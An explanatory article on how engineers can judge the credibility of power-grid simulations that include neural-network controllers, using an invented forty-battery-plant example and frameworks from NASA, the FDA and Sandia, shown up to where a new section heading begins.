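# Validating infrastructure simulations of learned controllers when there are no data from extreme states

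## Learned controllers, cascades and the missing data

Engineers who plan power grids, gas networks and water systems use computer simulations to predict the effects of disturbances. A planner might simulate the loss of two transmission lines on a hot evening to see whether it would black out a city. The simulation produces a sequence of voltages, flows and disconnections, which engineers usually check against measurements from the real system. For the worst disturbances, there are few or no measurements. Validation is harder when some of the equipment runs under controllers trained on data, because good behaviour in ordinary conditions is weak evidence about behaviour in conditions that nobody has recorded.

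### What a grid simulation computes

A grid simulation moves a description of the network forward through time in small steps. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, describe a research simulator called COSMIC that holds the state of the grid in three groups of variables:

- x contains quantities that change smoothly, such as the speed of a generator's rotor. They follow differential equations, dx/dt = f(t, x, y, z).
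- y contains quantities such as the voltage at each bus (a node where lines, generators and loads meet). They must satisfy the power flow equations at every instant, g(t, x, y, z) = 0, which require the power entering each bus to equal the power leaving it.
- z contains zeros and ones that mark whether each line or block of load is connected. An entry changes when a condition of the form h(t, x, y, z) < 0 fails for long enough.

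The third group represents protection. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and disconnects equipment when the reading crosses a threshold. Most relays also have a timer, so that a brief swing does not trip them. COSMIC includes a relay for line temperature, which it models as dT/dt = rF² − kT, where T is the line's temperature above the surrounding air, F is the current, and r and k are constants for heating and cooling. Song and colleagues chose the constants so that a line trips after 60 seconds if its current jumps from its normal rating to its highest emergency rating. Their undervoltage relay cuts off a quarter of a load if the voltage there stays too low for half a second.

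Controllers are part of f. A governor raises a turbine's power when the grid's frequency falls, and an exciter holds a generator's voltage near its target. In COSMIC, both are short formulas that an engineer can read. Many newer plants, including solar farms and batteries, connect through inverters, which are electronic converters whose software sets the current they feed to the grid.

In a small test case from the same work, Song and colleagues removed one line from a nine-bus network ten seconds into the run. The remaining flows swung, and a relay on a second line started its half-second timer. When the timer ran out, the second line tripped and the network split into two islands. At about 10.2 seconds the voltage at one load fell below 92% of normal, and at 10.7 seconds the load's relay shed a quarter of the demand there. This is a small cascade, a sequence of failures in which each makes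 further failures more likely. On large grids, cascades usually spread through overloads, because the power that a lost line carried moves to neighbouring lines and may trip them too.

How a simulated cascade ends can depend heavily on assumptions that hardly matter in normal operation. When Song and colleagues removed two lines from the nine-bus network and varied only the formula for how demand responds to voltage, some formulas left the equations without a solution in part of the network, and COSMIC counts that part as blacked out. They also compared COSMIC with a simpler simulator that has no machine dynamics. The two tended to give similar results for the early stages of a cascade but substantially different results for the later ones. In *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022) identify the computing burden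 and the need for extensive data that are often unavailable as the two main barriers to detailed models.

### How a power failure reaches other networks

Electricity failures spread because other infrastructures run on electric motors and electronics. Gas wells, processing plants and some pipeline compressors need grid power. When they lose it, pipeline pressure falls over the following hours, and gas-fired power stations downstream may run short of fuel, which deepens the electricity shortage. This happened in Texas in February 2021, when power cuts shut down some gas facilities during a freeze. Water utilities pump water up to towers and reservoirs, so taps keep running until the stored water is gone. Mobile phone masts and telephone exchanges switch to batteries, and some have generators. Once this backup power runs out, repair crews lose a means of coordinating, and grid operators may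 lose readings from substations that depend on public networks.

A modeller can represent each of these links, like a relay, as a threshold with a timer. A phone mast's battery lasts a certain number of hours, for example, and a shorter outage has no effect on the mast. The forecasts for gas, water and telecoms therefore depend on the outage depth and duration predicted by the grid simulation, and any error in those predictions carries over into these forecasts.

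### Learned controllers and off-distribution inputs

A learned controller gets its rule for turning measurements into actions from data or from trial and error in a simulator. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make actions that scored well more likely.

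Trial and error on live equipment is dangerous, so learned controllers are usually trained first on models built from recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a case where exploratory actions could have overheated the servers. The engineers recorded data from a test facility, built prediction models from the recordings, and trained the controller on those models before connecting it to the real cooling system. Both the controller and the models depend on what the recordings contain.

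An off-distribution input is unlike those in the controller's training data. It can be a single reading, such as a voltage lower than any in the data, or an unusual combination of ordinary readings, such as low voltage together with high frequency. A network's good performance on familiar inputs does not determine how it responds to off-distribution ones.

Suppose a network N takes a voltage v, as a fraction of normal, and returns a command N(v). All its training voltages lie between 0.90 and 1.10. A second network adds the term c × max(0, 0.90 − v) to N(v), where c is a weight. Terms of this shape are very common in neural networks. The added term is zero at every voltage of 0.90 or more, so the two networks match on all the training data, and on any test data from the same range, whatever the value of c. At a voltage of 0.40 they differ by 0.5c, so the second network's command is one unit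 higher than N(0.40) if c = 2 and one unit lower if c = −2. The error on the training data is the same for every value of c, so c depends on its random starting value and on any general penalty on large weights that the programmer included.

Real neural networks rarely contain a term so neatly separate from the rest, but many settings of their weights still fit the same data almost equally well and give different outputs outside it. Capping a controller's command at the equipment's rating limits how large a wrong action can be, but the action can still be wrong.

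In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) forced line outages on controllers in a grid simulator. Plain reinforcement-learning controllers were brittle, while methods built only around safety rules were overly conservative. Malik proposes placing a separate check between the learned controller and the grid. The evidence for both the problem and the remedy comes from simulation.

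### Why the records lack extreme states

Operators work to keep the grid away from extreme states. The standard planning rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any one major component, and control rooms reschedule power stations when that margin shrinks. Years of operating records therefore contain only a handful of severe minutes. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's load, points out that a successful model needs a lot of data representative of the scenarios in question. It describes much of ERCOT's own data as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and difficult to access.

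Protection also cuts short the record of the severe minutes that do occur. If a relay disconnects a plant half a second into a voltage dip, the data are what statisticians call censored, because they show the controller's response up to the trip but not how it would have handled the rest of the dip.

Recorders are also too few and too slow. Control-room telemetry typically arrives every few seconds, while inverters can react within milliseconds. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees reliability rules for the US bulk power system, ordered that the owners of registered inverter-based plants install equipment to record disturbances. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) recounts that directive. The directive applies only to plants above a size threshold, so it does not cover rooftop solar systems,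 which can also disconnect in large numbers.

A new controller has no operating history. Even an excellent recording of a past blackout shows the grid under its old controls, and retraining or updating the controller makes later recordings partly obsolete too.

Engineers could in principle create the missing data by pushing real equipment into an extreme state. But the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the US reliability standards, declined to make owners of some older plants develop detailed models through stress testing, partly because deliberately stressing a working plant could itself endanger reliability. FERC accepted this reasoning in the same order.

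Training a controller on simulated extremes does not replace the missing data either. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) built a learned controller for stopping cascades. They replayed several possible remedial actions from each of 2,860 simulated grid states that followed the outage of one or two components, producing 22,880 simulated futures for training and testing. In the simulator, the share of runs that ended in terminal failure fell from 53.3% with no intervention to 12.2% with the controller. The disagreement that Song and colleagues found suggests that the simulator could misplace the later stages of a cascade. If it does, the same error affects both the controller's training and its test.

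### Verification, validation and the prediction that escapes both

FERC's 2026 order set the meanings of "model validation" and "model verification" in the US grid standards. NERC defines model validation as "the process of comparing simulation results with measurements". Model verification means "confirming that model structure and parameter values are representative" of the equipment's design and settings, which engineers do by reviewing the documentation.

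Validation requires a simulated result and a measured result for the same conditions. Suppose a simulation predicts that a region-wide voltage dip, deeper than any on record, would disconnect 3,000 megawatts. No one can validate that prediction directly, because there are no measurements from such a dip. Engineers can validate the simulation's behaviour in milder events, or the behaviour of single components on a test bench, but they need a further argument that the model still holds in the deeper dip.

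That argument is strong for some parts of the model. The balance of power at a bus, for example, follows from physical law and holds at any voltage. But the calculation above shows that a neural network's performance on the data provides no such argument for its response.

A neural network is only arithmetic, so an exact copy in the simulation gives the same output as the installed controller for any given input, extreme or not. Verification is therefore valuable, because an engineer can confirm that the two have the same weights and settings. But modellers often do not have an exact copy, and even an exact copy receives its inputs from the rest of the simulation, whose voltages and frequencies in the extreme state nobody has compared with measurements. Outside the training range, a small error in those inputs can produce a large difference in the controller's command.

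Agreement between two simulators does not make up for missing measurements from extreme states. Song and colleagues compared COSMIC with a commercial program on the nine-bus network and found an average difference within 0.11%, after setting several time constants to zero or nearly zero to make the two models match. Their comparison with historical data comes closer to validation, since the sizes of the blackouts in a batch of random double outages correlated well with historical trends. But a simulator can get the overall frequency of large blackouts about right and still be wrong about a particular one, and the historical blackouts happened on grids with conventional controls.

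### Where learned controllers run today

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe learned controllers that directly run a few industrial processes and buildings. On transmission grids, machine learning is used mostly for forecasting and advice.

The clearest case of direct control is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), the automation company that built the system, announced in October 2025 that several reinforcement-learning agents there directly control acid gas removal, the stage that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and kept the existing safety functions in place, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa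 commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, Yokogawa defines this kind of AI as able to handle situations it has not met before "to a certain extent", but no measured result accompanies the definition.

Learned controllers have a longer record in cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind and Google at two commercial facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that very large data centres have used learned models to tune cooling set points. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a learned system for optimising combustion in four Chinese coal plants, where operators consult it as they adjust the boilers.

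Grid operators have been more cautious. ERCOT's 2025 paper lists two tools in use, one that forecasts the charge of the state's batteries and one that forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, and a third under development to find errors in market prices. It mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible technique for future work. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association of power system engineers, drew on a survey of 109 participants in 2022 and 2023, 58 of them system operators. The five uses it selected as mature and of interest were renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management, all parts of a human operator's workflow.

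News from 2026 follows the same pattern. China Southern Power Grid (2026) promoted an agent that drafts network planning reports in ten minutes. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will work with Amazon Web Services to develop and test decision aids for operators. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (December 2026) describes work by ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on planning new grid connections.

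Learned control of the transmission grid itself is still at the research stage. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with power system operators, shows that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the physical constraints of real systems. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of methods for rerouting power by switching, calls the gap between simulated test cases and real grids a significant challenge. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists the need for robust performance under "rare but critical contingencies" as an obstacle to deployment.

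There are few field data on learned controllers, and almost none from extreme states. None of these operators, vendors and laboratories reports how a learned controller behaved in a major grid disturbance. Most accounts of deployment come from the companies that built the systems and cover efficiency in normal operation. There may be more learned controllers in service than have been reported, particularly in water works, wind farms, inverter software and Chinese dispatch centres, since a vendor can ship one without announcing it. For now, the severe disturbances available for study involve conventional automatic controls, so any conclusions drawn from them about learned controllers are inferences.

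## Stating the prediction and how much credibility it needs

How much error is acceptable in a prediction depends on the decision it will inform. The modeller's first task, before running the simulation, is therefore to write down the decision, the quantity of interest (the number the decision depends on), the conditions in which the simulation must predict that number, and the size of error that would change the decision.

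### Forty battery plants

An invented grid has forty battery plants of 50 MW each, all running copies of one vendor's neural-network controller with the same weights and settings. One evening all forty are discharging at full power, supplying 2,000 MW in total. Other power stations hold 1,200 MW in reserve, so the grid can absorb a sudden loss of that size. It can therefore withstand 24 plants tripping (1,200 MW), but a cascade starts if 25 trip (1,250 MW).

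The operating records contain voltage dips only down to 0.80 of normal. The case to be judged is a dip to 0.40 that lasts 150 milliseconds, roughly the time that slower protection takes to disconnect a short circuit. The four entries might read as follows:

- Decision: whether the grid operator lets all forty plants discharge at full power together, or caps their combined output at 1,200 MW, which the grid could afford to lose entirely.
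- Quantity of interest: the megawatts of battery output lost after the dip. A plant counts as lost if it disconnects, and also if it stays connected but delivers nothing, because the grid is 50 MW short either way.
- Conditions: a dip to 0.40 for 150 milliseconds, forty plants at 50 MW, and the software version and settings now installed.
- Error that would change the decision: any underestimate large enough to hide a loss of more than 1,200 MW.

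The last entry depends on what the simulation predicts. If it predicts a loss of 200 MW (four plants), twenty more plants than predicted could trip and the operator would still have been right to allow full power. If it predicts 1,100 MW (22 plants), three more than predicted are enough to start the cascade.

A margin of twenty plants is generous only if the simulation's errors are scattered across plants. Identical controllers that receive the same voltage issue the same command, so if the simulation is wrong about one plant at 0.40, it is probably wrong about most of them. The true loss could then be 2,000 MW when the prediction was zero. The operator needs to know whether the simulation correctly predicts if the whole group trips, and a percentage error averaged over plants is of little help with that.

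If the simulation wrongly predicts a mass trip, the operator caps the plants unnecessarily and leaves 800 MW of battery power unused. If it wrongly predicts that the plants will stay on, a region may lose its electricity. The second mistake is much worse, so a prediction of safety needs better evidence than a prediction of danger.

### How credibility frameworks set the evidence

Engineers in other fields have developed frameworks for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs, based on what depends on it. Applying them to learned controllers on a grid extends them beyond the uses they were written for.

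The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published ASME V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those devices, based its November 2023 guidance on the standard. The FDA webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), presented by FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan, explains the guidance. The manufacturer starts with a question of interest, which must be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is specific enough. The manufacturer then describes the context of use, which covers what the model represents, how its outputs help to answer the question, and what other evidence will be considered.

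The next step is to assess model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer relies on the simulation compared with other evidence, such as bench tests. Decision consequence is the harm that follows from a wrong answer. The FDA stresses that this harm is the same whether the wrong answer comes from the model or from somewhere else. A higher risk calls for more rigour in each part of the evidence. For example, the number of samples in a validation test can range from one to a statistically meaningful set, and a medium risk could justify a number in between. The manufacturer argues that the planned evidence will be enough before collecting it, and afterwards judges whether the evidence obtained is enough.

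The FDA guidance covers models built from physical laws and known mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine learning. For hybrid models that combine the two, the agency recommends assessing the mechanistic and machine-learning parts separately as far as possible. A grid simulation that contains a learned controller is a hybrid model.

In a January 2025 draft on AI models used in decisions about drugs, the FDA kept the same two-part measure of risk, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the agency's hypothetical case of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, where an AI model alone decides which patients stay in hospital. The FDA would rate both influence and consequence as high. The battery example gets the same ratings because the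 simulation is the only evidence about the deep dip and a wrong answer could black out a region.

NASA began its *Standard for Models and Simulations* after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current revision, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), rates influence from 1 to 5 and consequence from I to V, and combines the two in a coloured grid. Simulations in the red boxes are clear candidates for meeting all 43 requirements. For those in the yellow boxes, managers decide together with NASA's technical authority. Engineers then grade the model and its results on eleven factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A revised companion handbook (NASA, 2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

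Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, developed a third framework. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, grade a simulation effort from 0 to 3 on six elements:

- how faithfully it represents the system's geometry
- how far its models rest on physics
- whether the code is correct
- how large the numerical errors are
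- how well the results compare with experiments
- how thoroughly the analysts have treated uncertainty

A project also states the level it requires for each element. In one of their illustrations, the assessed scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the required scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, so four of the six elements fall short and the other two exactly match the required level.

These scores measure the quality of the work behind a prediction, not its accuracy. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users often confused the two. In their example, analysts who had ignored uncertainty begin to vary the strength of the welds in a component, and their uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. The prediction is no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows something about how wrong it could be. The scores are also judgements. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive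 capability maturity model*, call a later version of the framework an expert elicitation tool.

### Grading the battery example

The NASA standard suits the example best because it has a separate grade for using a model outside its tested range. The first thing to grade is influence, which is 5 ("controlling") when the simulation is the only information available. Credible results from another model would lower it to 4, but a second simulator using the same vendor's controller model would share that model's errors and should hardly count.

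NASA's consequence table refers to missions and hardware, so a grid operator would have to adapt it, which the standard allows. Its top level, V, includes death or permanent disability. A large blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating, so the example scores V for consequence. More lenient scores of 4 for influence and IV for consequence would still put it in a red box.

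The grades depend partly on what the modeller has. Suppose the modeller has an exact copy of the controller, which is the favourable case. Five of the eleven factors then matter most:

| NASA factor | Best level within reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 4 | Engineers can test the code and its connections as thoroughly as they choose |
| Validation | 2 | The measurements stop at 0.80 |
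| Use assessment | 1 | A dip to 0.40 departs substantially from earlier uses |
| Uncertainty characterisation | 1 | Engineers can name the sources of error at 0.40, but have no data to size them |
| Results robustness | 4 | Repeated runs show which inputs change the result |

The battery simulation can earn a validation grade of 2 without any evidence about the deep dip. Level 2 requires only that some important outputs match measurements from a representative system within its range of operation. The higher levels depend on what NASA calls the domain of validation, the region that encloses all the successful comparisons. Level 3 requires that domain to span a significant part of what the real system does or is intended to do and to cover every important output, and level 4 requires it to span everything the system does or is intended to do. The records fall short of level 3 because they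 cover only a third of the distance from normal voltage down to 0.40 and do not include the output that matters, the loss in a deep dip.

Without the exact copy, the grade could be even lower. NASA allows no level above 1 until engineers have shown that the model's concept is sound. A modeller who replaced the neural network with a guessed formula would struggle to show that.

Effort alone can raise the verification and robustness grades to the top of the scale, but the other three will stay low until someone produces new evidence, for instance by testing a real controller. The average of the five grades is 2.4, which looks respectable but hides the three low grades. NASA advises against combining grades this way. Oberkampf and colleagues compare it to predicting when a chain will break from the average strength of its links, and they recommend reporting the minimum, average and maximum together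 if managers insist on a summary.

The gap is just as clear on Sandia's scale. Comparisons made under conditions not directly relevant to the intended use get level 1 for validation, but high-consequence decisions that rest mainly on simulation commonly call for level 3.

### Whether anyone can validate such a model

Some critics think that grading validation at all concedes too much. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They had in mind models of groundwater and of sites for nuclear waste, among others. Their argument runs roughly like this:

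1. To verify a model is to show that it is true. People can do this only for closed systems, such as formal logic, in which they know every element that bears on the result.
2. Natural systems are open. A model of groundwater needs the permeability of rock that nobody has drilled, and it relies on further assumptions about how to interpret measurements and scale them up.
3. If the model disagrees with an observation, the disagreement does not show which input or assumption is wrong. If it agrees, two errors may have cancelled out.
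4. Different models can give the same output, so agreement cannot single out one of them as true. Reasoning that the model must be true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.
5. Agreement in the past does not guarantee agreement in the future, because the system may change or enter conditions that the observations did not include.

They concluded that observations can confirm a model to some degree but can never prove it true. In their view, the word "validated" misleads the public, who take it to mean "true". They considered models most useful for testing ideas and exploring what might happen.

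A power grid is partly a natural system and partly a machine, and engineers know its lines and transformers far better than geologists know an aquifer. This weakens the second premise. But the grid is still an open system, since nobody knows exactly what every customer has plugged in or how every relay is set. The fourth premise applies especially strongly to learned controllers, because networks that agree on all the ordinary data can still give opposite commands in a deep dip.

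The engineering reply is that most of this is true but matters little. Oberkampf and colleagues write that engineers are typically not concerned with "the philosophical concept of 'truth' as in science", but with whether a prediction is useful for a decision and accurate enough for it. On this view, validation means measuring how far a model's results differ from experiment, and a model that passes for one purpose can fail for another. The operator must also decide tonight whether to cap the batteries, and would have less information without the simulation.

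The reply is right that truth is the wrong standard. In the battery example, a prediction of 200 MW could be off by 1,000 MW and still support the right choice. But calling a prediction accurate enough requires knowing how large its error might be in the conditions of use. Oberkampf and colleagues separate three tasks that people often group together as validation: measuring the model's error where experiments exist, estimating the uncertainty where it must extrapolate, and deciding whether the result is adequate. The first is impossible at 0.40, so the uncertainty there has to be estimated by some means other than comparison with experiments.

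For dips down to about 0.80, the engineers have the stronger argument, because they can measure the error and compare it with what the decision allows. Below that, Oreskes and her co-authors are right that past agreement is little evidence of accuracy, unless there is a separate reason to expect the error to stay small. Physical law provides such a reason for the flow of power through the lines. For the neural network, the closest equivalent is an exact copy of the controller together with trustworthy inputs. This is why the later work has to treat the well-founded and uncertain parts of the model separately. It is also why the model should be described as "adequate for this decision, for these reasons", and never simply as "validated".

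### Measuring the wrong thing

The written statement can go wrong if the modeller picks a quantity of interest because data exist for it. Suppose the forty plants stayed connected through every recorded dip, and the modeller reports that the simulated output matched the measured output to within 2%. This match can't show whether the simulation predicts trips correctly, because a simulation in which the plants could never trip, at any voltage, would have matched just as well.

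The frameworks only partly prevent this. NASA's level 2 for validation requires a match on only some of the important outputs, and Sandia's level 1 allows outputs that are not directly relevant to the application. A modeller can honestly claim either level with the 2% figure. It is safer to write down the megawatts lost in the deep dip first, then list each measured quantity as indirect evidence, with the reason for thinking the two are connected. If the only reason is that both are outputs of the same simulation, the measured quantity adds very little.

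### Setting the threshold after the results

The other common mistake is to wait until the simulation has finished before deciding what result or error is acceptable. Suppose the simulation of the battery plants predicts a loss of 1,100 MW. The grid can absorb 1,200 MW, so a manager who wants the plants running can call this a pass, although losing three more plants would start a cascade. If the operator had stated beforehand that it would accept a loss of at most 600 MW, half of what the grid can absorb, the same result would have been a clear failure.

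The tolerance for comparisons with measurements can drift in the same way. For a favourable comparison, NASA requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the data. If the plants' output fell by 100 ± 10 MW in a recorded dip and the simulation gives a fall of 130 ± 10 MW, the ranges are 90 to 110 and 120 to 140, and the comparison fails. With a recorder accurate only to within 25 MW, the measured range becomes 75 to 125 and the same simulation passes. Overlap is only a minimum, and NASA expects each project to define its own criteria. Deriving a tolerance in megawatts from the decision, before anyone looks at the data, prevents poor measurements from making the test easier.

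Oberkampf and colleagues call accuracy requirements "an ethereal and ever-changing goal" that shifts with the decision maker's attitude to risk, the budget and the schedule. They therefore grade the simulation without regard to any requirement and compare the two afterwards. This keeps wishful thinking out of the grades, but it can still influence the requirement, because whoever sets the requirement may already have seen the grades.

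V&V 40 works in the opposite order and sets the requirements first. According to a webinar summary from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, this also limits how much simulation, testing and documentation a project has to do. The standard still allows revision. Slides on the IMAG wiki, a US government site for biomedical modelling, explain that a team that cannot carry out its plan may need to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the required credibility. This is legitimate when the decision itself changes. If the operator caps the batteries at 1,200 MW, a mass trip no longer starts a cascade, and the simulation can reasonably need less credibility. The lower requirement is not justified if the plants still run at full power and only the wording has changed.

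The FDA also allows manufacturers to argue, after gathering the evidence, that it is sufficient even though some goals were not met. As a safeguard, they must give their rationale in writing, and the FDA recommends that they bring it the whole plan before they gather the evidence. A grid operator could similarly file the four entries, dated, with its regulator before the first run. Anyone who later changed the 600 MW limit would then have to do so openly and explain why.

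## Finding the parts of the model used beyond their evidence

After writing down the number to predict, the modeller finds which parts of the simulation would be used outside the conditions in which anyone has checked them. In a dip to 0.40, some parts of a grid model are as reliable as in normal operation, while others are little better than guesses. Engineers can identify the guesses systematically and then test whether they affect the decision.

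### Predictive validation

A method for doing this comes from Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*. They call it predictive validation, and they designed it for simulations that combine trusted physical theory with less certain components. Their worked example is mechanical, so applying the method to a power grid extends it. They write the trusted theory as

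R(u, τ; r) = 0

Here u is the state the simulation solves for, r describes the scenario, and τ is a quantity the theory needs but does not supply. For the battery grid, R would be the circuit laws and the balance of power at each bus. The state u is the voltages and flows, r is the evening's demand and the location and duration of the short circuit, and τ is the current each battery plant feeds into the grid.

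The modeller has to supply τ with an embedded model,

τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ)

where s contains conditions that matter to this component, such as its software version, and θ contains numbers that the modeller can adjust. Two kinds of result follow from the solved state:

y = Y(u, τ; r) and q = Q(u, τ; r)

The first, y, stands for measured quantities, such as a plant's output in a recorded dip. (In the earlier description of the simulator COSMIC, y meant the bus voltages.) The second, q, is the quantity of interest, which nobody has measured in the conditions that matter.

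Because the embedded model is only an approximation, Oliver and colleagues add an error term directly to it:

τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ) + ε(u; s, α)

The error ε is random, and α sets its properties, such as its spread. The sum τₘ + ε goes into R, Y and Q, so the same error affects both the measured and the unmeasured results.

The work then has three steps, starting with calibration. The modeller begins with a range of plausible values for θ and α and uses Bayes' theorem to narrow it with the measurements D:

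p(θ, α | D) ∝ p(θ, α) × p(D | θ, α)

The left side is the probability of each pair of values given the measurements. It is proportional to the pair's probability before the measurements, multiplied by the probability that the model would produce those measurements with that pair.

In the validation step, the modeller checks whether every measurement, including the calibration data, is a plausible outcome of the model with all its uncertainties. For each measurement, the modeller computes γ, the probability the model assigns to outcomes less likely than the one observed. If γ falls below a tolerance such as 0.05 or 0.01, the model fails. If every measurement passes, the model is not yet invalidated, but it may still be wrong about q.

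The last step, predictive assessment, addresses that doubt. The modeller checks whether q is sensitive to anything in the embedded model that the data neither informed nor tested, and whether any embedded model is used outside its domain of applicability, the range of conditions in which engineers have reason to trust it. Comparing the uncertainty in q with what the decision allows is worthwhile only after these checks. Oliver and colleagues concede that none of this can detect a phenomenon that nobody thought to include if it affects q but not the measurements.

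### Why correcting the outputs is not enough

A more common approach, which Oliver and colleagues trace to the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, leaves the embedded model alone and corrects its results:

y = Y(u, τₘ; r) + δ(r; α)

The modeller can fit α because measurements of y exist. Correcting the prediction would require a second term, δ′, so that q = Q(u, τₘ; r) + δ′(r; β). Fitting β would require measurements of q, and the prediction is needed because there are none. The fitted δ can't replace δ′, because knowing y does not determine q.

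Suppose the simulation overstates each battery plant's output by 3 MW in dips to between 0.80 and 0.90. Subtracting 3 MW makes the simulated output match the records. But the quantity of interest is the megawatts lost in a dip to 0.40, which depends mainly on how many plants trip. No plants tripped in the records, and there is no rule for converting the 3 MW error into a number of trips at 0.40.

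Now suppose the modeller traces the 3 MW to voltage sensors that read 0.02 too low, and puts that error inside the plant model. The model still accounts for the recorded 3 MW, but the error also changes the simulation of the deep dip. When the voltage at a plant's terminals is 0.51, its sensor now reads 0.49, and if its relay trips below 0.50, the plant disconnects.

This helps only if the sensors are also wrong by 0.02 in a deep dip. Putting the error term in the right place lets an engineer carry it over to new conditions, but does not show that the error is the same size there. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) calls it "questionable" to extrapolate an error term beyond the data that informed it, and "inherently dangerous" to do so with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that modellers often use for such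 terms.

### The spring and the warm damper

Oliver and colleagues illustrate their method with a weight on a spring, slowed by a damper. The trusted theory is Newton's second law, m·a = f_spring + f_damper. The embedded models are the usual linear formulas, in which the spring's force is −k times the position and the damper's is −c times the velocity. The modeller has nine noisy readings of position for a mass of 1 and nine for a mass of 2, and must predict the highest speed of a mass of 5.

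The readings come from an invented "true" system in which the damper fluid warms up as it moves, so c changes with time. The modeller does not know this. Oliver and colleagues work through three cases, which differ in what the modeller does know.

In one version, the modeller believes the formulas are right and only k and c are uncertain. Calibration on the mass of 1 gives k ≈ 2.95, close to the true 3, and c ≈ 0.8. The errors are small, but for several readings γ is about one in a million or less, so the model fails on its own calibration data. Oliver and colleagues reject it for prediction, because a modeller who cannot explain the errors cannot estimate how large they will be for a mass of 5.

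In another version, the modeller suspects that the damper formula is wrong but has no idea how. Oliver and colleagues conclude that the model then can't be used to extrapolate, however well it fits the data.

In the remaining version, someone has noticed that the damper gets warm, so the modeller can reason that a heavier mass loses energy to the damper more slowly and that the fluid's temperature, and with it c, should therefore vary less. The modeller treats c as a random quantity and calibrates its average and spread on the mass of 1. Now γ never falls below about 0.4, and the readings for the mass of 2 are plausible too. When the modeller recalibrates on the mass of 2 alone as a further check, the spread in c falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected. The true answer for the mass of 5 has reasonable probability under the resulting prediction.

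The readings and formulas were the same each time, so only the observation about the warm damper gave the modeller a reason to expect the error to shrink in the new conditions. The example is easy because Oliver and colleagues built the fault into the damper themselves. Two masses are also weak evidence for a trend that has to extend to a mass of 5. For a neural network, an engineer rarely has a comparable observation, and the earlier calculation with two networks showed that the training data alone do not limit the error outside their range.

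### From single components to the whole system

Oliver and colleagues arrange experiments in a pyramid, with many simple ones at the bottom and a few complicated ones at the top. For the battery plants, the levels from the bottom up might be:

- the controller software alone, running on recorded or invented inputs
- one inverter and its controller on a test bench
- a whole plant in service during a recorded dip
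- the region's grid during a recorded disturbance

Experiments at the bottom of the validation hierarchy are cheap and well controlled. Each involves only one or a few embedded models, so the errors of different models do not mix and the results are good for calibration. Experiments near the top are rarer and usually produce poorer data, but they are essential for validation because they test several models together and can expose effects that nobody has modelled.

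A bench test can reach 0.40 with only one inverter, and records from the grid, which has all forty plants, stop at 0.80. The modeller therefore has to argue that each plant behaves at 0.40 as the inverter did on the bench, and that the circuit laws combine the plants correctly. The weakest part of this argument is the interaction between plants, because a model that matches each plant alone could still be wrong about all forty together. *Network Interdependency-Informed Power System Dynamic Trajectory Prediction* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some existing learned models of inverters accumulate significant prediction errors when a simulation uses several of them at once.

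A test high in the pyramid also provides no evidence about a component it does not exercise. If the batteries were idle during a recorded disturbance, the simulation could reproduce the recording perfectly with any controller model. The modeller should change the controller model and check whether the match with a past outage gets worse before counting that match as evidence for the model.

### What stays inside its range during a cascade

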